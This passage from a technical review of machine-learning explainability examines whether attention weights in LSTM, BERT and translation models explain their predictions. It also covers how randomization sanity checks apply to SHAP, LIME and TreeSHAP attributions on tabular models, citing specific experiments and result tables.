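The formula shows why the two classes differ. Suppose a summary of average length, 1,858 words, has one word with a score of 5 and all the others have −2. With all the attention on that word, the probability of diabetes is 0.99, while equal weights bring the average score down to almost −2 and the probability to 0.12. In a summary without such a word, every score is −2 and shuffling the weights changes nothing. This account fits Tutek and Šnajder's finding that every change they made to the attention on Diabetes reduced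 F1 to zero, meaning the model no longer identified any positive cases.

### Uniform weights and a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed what the shuffled and adversarial weights show. In the original model, a trained component computes the attention from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand for each text, without a model that would produce them. Their search could also choose from very many sets of weights that give the same prediction, because an IMDb review averages 179 words and the prediction is a single number.

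Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention provides one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't refute it. This is a fair reply if an explanation only needs to be a plausible account of the prediction. It is less convincing if the goal is to know which words the model relied on, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that researchers looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

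In "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the model needs attention at all. They trained LSTMs with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On AG News, F1 was 0.960 with uniform attention and 0.964 with learned attention. On classifying posts as hockey or baseball, it was 0.934 with uniform attention and 0.942 with learned attention. They dropped both datasets, reasoning that attention can't be a useful test case where it adds nothing to performance.

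They also trained a simpler model that processes each word separately and fixed its attention weights in advance. If weights taken from the LSTM help a model that can't use context, those weights must contain some information about which words matter. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple model, uniform | Simple model, its own learned weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
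|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself, though only slightly better on SST. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. It doesn't show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on the words with high weights, because the weights come from a network that has read the whole text, and they can help another model for that reason alone.

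The adversary in the last column is a complete second LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to match the original LSTM's predictions while diverging from its attention weights. On each dataset, they found an adversary with an F1 score as good as the original's and an average attention divergence above 0.4. When they trained the second LSTM only to match predictions, its attention stayed close to the original's, with divergences between 0.04 and 0.10.

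The adversary's weights were poor guides for the simple model except on Anemia. But these weights came from a more extreme setting, with average divergences of 0.58 to 0.65, and the adversary's own F1 on Diabetes had dropped to 0.690. It is unknown whether weights from the milder adversaries would also be poor guides.

On the Diabetes dataset, altering attention after training also has a different effect from training without it. In Tutek and Šnajder's experiments, forcing uniform attention on a trained LSTM reduced F1 to zero, but an LSTM trained with uniform attention reached 0.706. When attention is fixed from the start, the encoder can learn hidden states that still work when averaged. A permutation experiment therefore measures how much one trained model depends on its attention, and gives little evidence about whether the task requires it.

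### How much attention varies between seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight LSTMs that differed only in the random seed, to judge how unusual the adversarial weights were. Attention was surprisingly stable across seeds on SST. On Diabetes, it varied a lot between seeds for patients without the disease, so a large divergence found by an adversary there is less impressive.

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained ten models per dataset, both LSTMs and convolutional networks, and compared the 20 percent of words with the most attention. On average, 40 to 60 percent of these words differed between seeds. Experiments with 100 seeds showed similar patterns. Diabetes was the least stable dataset and SST was among the most stable, which agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter.

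Attention matters most for the prediction on the Diabetes task, but it is also least stable there. The negative cases probably explain most of this instability. They make up about four fifths of the test set and contain no decisive word on which attention could concentrate, much like the artificial class that Loncour and colleagues defined by a missing name. Even in a positive case, the top 20 percent of a summary is some 370 words, of which only a few matter.

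Madhyastha and Jain found that gradient and LIME explanations vary in a similar way to attention, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the models. Averaging a network's weights over its training steps made all three kinds of explanation more stable. With averaging, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 89.8 to 90.2 percent on IMDb and fell by 1.5 points on Diabetes.

### Sentence pairs and translation

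In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested whether these findings extend beyond classifying a single text. They compared learned attention with uniform and random weights, applied either throughout training and testing or only at test time, and with permuted weights, applied only at test time.

The table gives results for one type of attention. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy or, for translation, BLEU points. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

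| Task and dataset | Learned attention | Uniform in training and test | Uniform at test only | Random at test only | Permuted at test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text: SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| One text: IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −6.4 | −5.1 |
| One text: AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| One text: Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −6.4 | −7.8 |
| Two texts: SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −43.1 | −41.0 |
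| Two texts: CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation: Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| Translation: News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −11.9 | −12.1 |

Vashishth and colleagues report that uniform attention in both training and test reduced performance on average by 0.1 percent for tasks on single texts and by about 50 percent for the other tasks. The figure for single texts appears too low, since their own results give about 0.6 percent, but the contrast is just as clear. Random weights in both training and test had nearly the same effect as uniform ones.

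"Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks" argues that, for a single text, attention is only a gate. Each word's weight depends on that word's own hidden state, apart from the scaling that makes the weights sum to 1, so the layer passes on more of some words and less of others. In two-text and translation models, the weights also depend on a second text or on the translation so far. The paper concludes that attention explains predictions only in these models.

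The difference described in the gate argument is real, but a gate can still reveal which words the model used. The design of the two-text models explains the large losses more directly. The output layer receives only the weighted average of the first text, and the second text affects only the weights. With uniform attention, the model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without any information about the hypothesis. Its accuracy on SNLI falls to 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three classes would give. A model that also passed the hypothesis directly to the output layer might lose much less.

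Translation depends on attention for a related reason. A translation model needs a different part of the source sentence for each word it produces, whereas a classifier makes one decision and many of its hidden states already contain the answer. Uniform attention gives the translation model the same average at every step, so it has to work out from its own state what it has already translated. Errors also accumulate, because each word influences the next. A model trained with uniform attention can partly adapt, and it scores 20.9 BLEU on Multi30k, a set of image descriptions, compared with 31.3 for a model with learned attention. Permuting the attention weights after training lowers the score to 1.6.

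Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. For IMDb film reviews, the annotators found the words relevant in 84 percent of the texts with the original weights and in 12 percent with permuted weights. Permuting the weights lowered accuracy from 91 to 84 percent on these texts and from 98 to 24 percent on bAbI. On film reviews, attention therefore usually looks sensible to a reader even though the prediction barely depends on it.

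Permuting BERT's attention weights layer by layer substantially reduced performance, even on single texts. BERT classifies from the marker token alone, so information from the words can reach the output layer only through attention, and shuffling the weights disrupts the whole computation. This is good evidence that BERT depends on its attention weights, but it doesn't show that the weights of any one layer explain a particular prediction.

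### Attention under the randomization tests

None of these experiments replaces the model's learned weights with random ones or trains it on shuffled labels. Part of the result of randomizing the weights can be predicted from the architecture. In the LSTM classifiers, the encoder and attention layer compute the attention weights $\alpha_t$ before the output layer, so randomizing the output layer can change every prediction without changing any attention weight. The same is true of attention rollout in vision transformers.

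A text has only one set of attention weights, however many classes there are. Vashishth and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film great but says it is too bad it isn't available on home video. The words "great", "too" and "bad" got the most weight, so the highlights mix evidence for both the positive and the negative class. Training with a new seed gives a different encoder and may move the attention to other words, but the new weights still don't distinguish between the classes. Variation between seeds is therefore not evidence that attention depends on the predicted class.

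Randomizing the encoder and the attention layer would usually change the attention weights. But with small random weights, attention is nearly uniform, so cosine similarity could stay high despite the change, as it did for Angelakis's flat maps. Attention can also be uniform after training. Tutek and Šnajder found that this always happened with the default starting values for one type of attention layer, and that changing the attention weights then had no effect on F1. Such a model could predict accurately but would fail the weight test, because its attention would be nearly the same before and after training. Drawing larger starting values solved the problem.

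The label randomization test needs the variation between seeds as a baseline. If 40 to 60 percent of the top words already differ between two models trained on correct labels, a difference of that size after training on shuffled labels is no evidence that attention reflects the labels. Two random selections of 20 percent of the words have a Jaccard overlap of about 11 percent, so the overlap after label randomization would have to be close to that to be convincing.

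A limited search found no study that runs either randomization test on the raw attention weights of BERT or a later text model. In the closest experiments, Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran both tests on BERT with Integrated Gradients, and Li and colleagues randomized the top layers but used attention weights multiplied by their gradients, which depend on the classification head. For images, *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that cascading randomization of the attention modules destroys its attention-based maps, as one would expect, since those modules compute the attention.

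Randomizing only the classification layer would leave every attention weight unchanged in BERT, as in the LSTMs. The effect on attention weights of randomizing the encoder layers, or of training on shuffled labels, remains an open question.

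## Tabular models, where there may be no weights to randomize

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a feature, such as age. The weight tests on images and text all randomized the layers of a neural network, but many people who work with tables use tree ensembles, which have no layers. They also often explain their models with LIME or KernelSHAP, which use only a model's outputs. Both facts change what the randomization tests can show.

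### Randomizing a tree ensemble

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a row, such as whether a passenger was under 13, until it reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the rows. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for both kinds of model from the structure of the trees. Shapley values are defined over all subsets of columns, and 30 columns have about a billion subsets, but *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) derives an algorithm whose running time grows only with $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the largest depth.

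The weight test needs an architecture that exists before training. A developer chooses the layers of a neural network in advance, and training only sets the weights. With a tree, training also decides which columns to split on, where, and how often. One could keep the splits and shuffle the predictions in the leaves, which would resemble randomizing only the head of a text classifier. But the splits would still hold much of what the trees had learned, and a column that no tree splits on would score zero both before and after the shuffle.

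The label test avoids this problem because it only requires the experimenter to shuffle the labels and train again. However, Adebayo and colleagues required their networks to memorize the shuffled labels. A forest of fully grown trees can do that, but a boosted ensemble of a few shallow trees may learn almost nothing and predict nearly the same value for every row.

Trees that memorize noise also favour columns with many distinct values. A column with 700 distinct values offers 699 places to split, while a yes-or-no column offers one, so the first has many more chances to fit the noise by luck. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) shows the effect on a list of Titanic passengers that includes their ID numbers. SHAP values gave the passenger ID a clearly non-zero importance, although it has no bearing on who survived. The paper attributes this to computing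 the scores on a mixture of rows that were used to train a tree and rows that were not. Permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the trees predict rows left out of training, did not give the ID this false importance.

An overfitted forest uses the passenger ID for the rows it has memorized, so a non-zero score describes the forest correctly, although the paper counts it against SHAP values. The result is more of a problem for the label test. If the ID scores high both in the forest trained on true labels and in one trained on shuffled labels, the two explanations will look alike even though TreeSHAP has described both forests accurately.

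### Shuffled outcomes as a null distribution

Statisticians have an older use for shuffled outcomes, which deals with this problem. They shuffle the outcome column many times, train a new model each time, and record the importance of every column. This gives each column a null distribution, the range of importance it reaches when nothing predicts the outcome. If $k$ of $m$ shuffled models give a column at least as much importance as the real model does, its p-value is

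$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + m}$$

Suppose an analyst trains 99 shuffled forests. The passenger ID has an importance of 0.12 in the real forest and at least that much in 60 of the shuffled ones, so its p-value is 0.61. Sex has an importance of 0.30, which no shuffled forest reaches, so its p-value is 0.01. The ID's many distinct values raise its importance in both the real and the shuffled forests, so the comparison removes that advantage.

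Shuffling the outcome breaks its link to the columns but leaves the columns and the relations between them intact. The label randomization test also shuffles the outcome, but it usually trains only one model on the shuffled data. It tests the importance measure itself, whereas comparing importances with a null distribution tests the columns and assumes that the measure works. An experimenter could combine the two by training many models on shuffled outcomes and checking whether the real model's explanation of a row falls outside the range of theirs.

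### When a method sees only the output

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) groups LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and occlusion as removal-based methods. Each removes some features, queries the model, and combines the outputs into scores. Most models need a value in every column, so the method has to fill the gaps. It can use a fixed baseline, values from random rows of the data (marginal removal), or values that are plausible given the remaining columns (conditional removal).

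Removal-based methods satisfy implementation invariance, apart from sampling noise, so the architecture can affect the explanation only through the function that the model computes. This prevents an altered backward pass from imposing its own pattern, as happens in Guided Backpropagation. The explanation may still miss some changes in the function. For example, Noise Sensitivity also uses only outputs, and it was insensitive to randomizing the output layer of the Atari agents.

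Lin and colleagues prove a bound on how much these explanations can change. For Shapley values and occlusion on $d$ features,

$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\;\max_z |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

where $\phi$ is the list of scores for a row $x$, and $f$ and $f'$ are the two models. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove a similar bound for LIME. With 11 columns, the factor is about 6.6 for Shapley values and about 15 for LIME with its default settings.

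A randomized network can easily give nearly the same output for every input, in which case the bounds imply a flat explanation. If a model's output is constant, its Shapley values and LIME coefficients are all zero. If the randomized network's output always stays within 0.01 of some constant, the vector of Shapley values has a length of at most 0.07, and the vector of LIME coefficients has a length of at most 0.15.

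An explanation that gives every feature the same score is correct here, but it can make the correlation undefined. Pearson correlation divides by the standard deviation of each list of scores, which is zero when a list is constant, and rank correlation has the same problem. Lin and colleagues had this problem with two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, and their curves have gaps where the randomized networks gave constant scores. Averaging only the remaining values leaves out the cases in which the explanation changed most. If the scores are almost constant, the correlation is defined but may reflect rounding or sampling error, as it probably did for one version of Integrated Gradients on BERT.

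RISE behaves differently because it subtracts nothing from its averages, so if a model always outputs 0.3, every feature gets a score of 0.3. Cosine similarity is undefined for all-zero scores and misleadingly high for flat maps like these, as on Angelakis's transformer. The Euclidean distance in the bound would avoid both problems.

Filling the gaps also creates rows that don't exist, such as a house with one room and four bedrooms. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, two columns were exact copies. One model gave the first copy a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 0, and the other model swapped these weights, so the two models agreed on every real row. Conditional removal gave them nearly the same Shapley values, but fixed baselines and marginal removal could produce large differences.

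Many tables have closely related columns, and a model can rely on any of them, so a label randomization test on tables also needs a baseline from models retrained on the true labels.

### An unusual value in a linear model

The bound limits how much explanations differ when two models are similar. It doesn't imply that explanations of very different models must differ, and a linear model shows how they can agree. Let $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$. With marginal removal, the SHAP value of column $j$ is

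$$\phi_j = w_j\,\big(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j]\big)$$

which is the column's weight times the distance of its value from the column's mean. The table shows one row under a trained model and under a model with unrelated weights.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value minus mean | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Trained weights | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| SHAP values, trained | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated weights | −0.8 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
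| SHAP values, unrelated | −3.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The rank correlation of the absolute scores is 1 because the columns have the same order by size both times, so SHAP fails the weight test completely by this measure. The rank correlation of the signed scores is −0.5.

If the unrelated weights come from a normal distribution, column 1 gets the largest score in at least 81 percent of draws, compared with a third if the values were equally unusual. A value's distance from the mean acts as an input multiplier, even though KernelSHAP never computes a gradient.

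Column 1 does move both predictions the most, so this result is not a flaw in SHAP. As Binder and colleagues argued for image networks, a faithful explanation can stay similar after randomization.

The null distribution helps with single rows too. If random weights have a standard deviation of 1, the SHAP values of the three columns have standard deviations of 4, 1 and 0.2 across random models. Dividing the trained model's scores by these standard deviations gives 0.5, 1 and 2, which are its weights. The result no longer shows which column contributed most to this prediction, so it is useful for the test but is not a better explanation. Averaging absolute SHAP values over many rows has a similar effect if the columns are on the same scale, because unusual values in individual rows then average out.

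LIME is less exposed to extreme values. By default, it splits each column into four bins with equal shares of the data. It generates new rows by picking bins at random, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from whether each column stayed in its original bin. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's coefficient is also the weight times a factor, but this factor depends only on the bin:

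$$\beta_j = w_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\big(\tilde\mu_{j,b^*} - \tilde\mu_{j,b}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the number of bins, $\tilde\mu_{j,b}$ is the mean of the generated values in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the bin of the original value. If the columns are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, the values 4 and 1 both fall into the top bin and get the same factor of about 1.7, while 0.2 gets about 0.4. The scores are about 0.9, 1.7 and 0.8 for the trained weights and −1.4, 1.2 and −0.6 for the unrelated ones. Column 2 ranks first with the trained weights and column 1 with the unrelated ones, so the ranking changes.

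The bins can also cause the opposite problem and make LIME look insensitive for a reason unrelated to the model. Garreau and von Luxburg spread the values of each column evenly between −10 and 10 and explained a row with central values. With four bins LIME gave the expected coefficients, but with five they were all close to zero, because the mean of the central bin equals the average of the others. Such a score stays near zero whatever the weights, like that of a black MNIST pixel under Integrated Gradients.

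### Cascading randomization on wine data

Lin and colleagues ran the cascade on a small, fully connected network that predicts from 11 measurements whether a white wine has a quality rating above 6. The dataset has 4,898 wines, 500 of them for testing. Eleven columns have only 2,048 subsets, so the researchers could compute the removal-based scores from all of them instead of sampling. They repeated the cascade with ten random seeds and compared the scores by Pearson and rank correlation.

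The correlations for the removal-based methods fell to nearly zero once the whole network was random, but those for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input stayed around 0.5. The pattern was similar on MNIST, where the correlations for these two methods decreased only slightly.

This is good evidence that removal-based explanations depend on the weights of a tabular network, but weaker evidence that they depend on them more than gradient-based explanations do. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same fixed baseline are identical, since both equal each feature's weight times its difference from the baseline. Any gap between them must come from the network's nonlinearity, different baselines or the way the researchers compared the scores.

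The correlation of around 0.5 that the two gradient-based methods kept over ten seeds most likely comes from how the scores were compared. All the methods named here are linear in the model, so random weights should give their scores random signs, as in the BERT cascade, and the signed correlation with the original scores should average zero over many random networks. The higher value suggests that the signs were dropped before the comparison, as in the earliest experiments on Integrated Gradients.

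For the same reason, the near-zero values for Shapley values and LIME are less impressive than they look. Comparing the overlap of the highest absolute scores with the overlap for unrelated models on the same rows would be more informative.

### Uncertainty of explanations on house prices

*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) applied both tests to California Housing, a dataset for predicting house prices. It tested whether an explanation's uncertainty increases when the model loses information, rather than whether the explanation itself changes. To measure uncertainty, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye explained the same prediction several times and took the standard deviation of each feature's score.

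The explanations vary between repetitions because the model does. At prediction time, Dropout switches off random units and DropConnect switches off random weights. Flipout draws the weights from a learned distribution. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starts. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye combined each of these with Guided Backpropagation and LIME on a small network with four fully connected layers. They randomized its weights from the input side upwards, the reverse of the order Adebayo and colleagues used. A combination passes the weight test if the uncertainty increases as more layers become random, and the label test if the uncertainty is higher after training on shuffled labels.

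| Uncertainty method | Guided Backpropagation, weights | Guided Backpropagation, labels | LIME, weights | LIME, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Only 7 of the 16 results are passes, and only the ensemble passed all four tests. The ensemble's pass for LIME under random weights is lenient, because uncertainty rose above the trained model's but did not keep rising as the researchers randomized more layers.

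The paper's summary table and figure captions agree with these results, but its conclusion does not. The conclusion states that Dropout and ensembles always pass with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients or LIME, although Dropout failed two of its four tests on this dataset. It also states that the other combinations fail, but Flipout with LIME passed the label test. The abstract states that ensembles pass with Integrated Gradients, but the researchers ran that method only with Dropout on CIFAR-10 photographs.

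Some of the failures may come from the scale of the scores. If randomizing a layer makes all the gradients ten times smaller, their standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, and the explanation appears more certain. This could be why the uncertainty with Flipout fell consistently as more layers became random. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye define a ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which would correct for this, but they use it only to draw pictures.

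The test also can't detect whether an explanation ignores the model. An explanation that changes completely after randomization could fail because it varies no more between repetitions than before, while one that keeps the same average scores could pass because its scores became noisier. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared the explanations themselves, and the SSIM for Guided Backpropagation's average map fell to about 0.1. That fits Hedström and colleagues' finding that Guided Backpropagation responds clearly when the randomization starts at the input.

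### The missing evidence for SHAP and LIME

The 2026 review by Sarpong and Commey tabulates published randomization results for each attribution method. The entries for KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LIME are blank, but according to the caption, a blank implies nothing about the method. RISE has no result either, because the paper that introduced it used other kinds of tests.

Sarpong and Commey searched for work published up to the end of 2024, and relevant results existed by then. KernelSHAP had clearly responded to a random head on text classifiers, Huber and colleagues had tested LIME and RISE on Atari agents, and Lin and colleagues' wine experiment had included both Shapley values and LIME. The review was not meant to be exhaustive, and its search terms included "sanity check", so the gap is probably due to how scattered these results are. Many of them appear in papers about robustness or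 about one kind of data.

The blank entry for TreeSHAP may be accurate. A limited search found no study that compares TreeSHAP explanations of a tree ensemble before and after label randomization, although the experiment needs only an ordinary tabular dataset and a few hundred retrained forests. The wine and housing studies both used small neural networks, so they don't cover tree ensembles.
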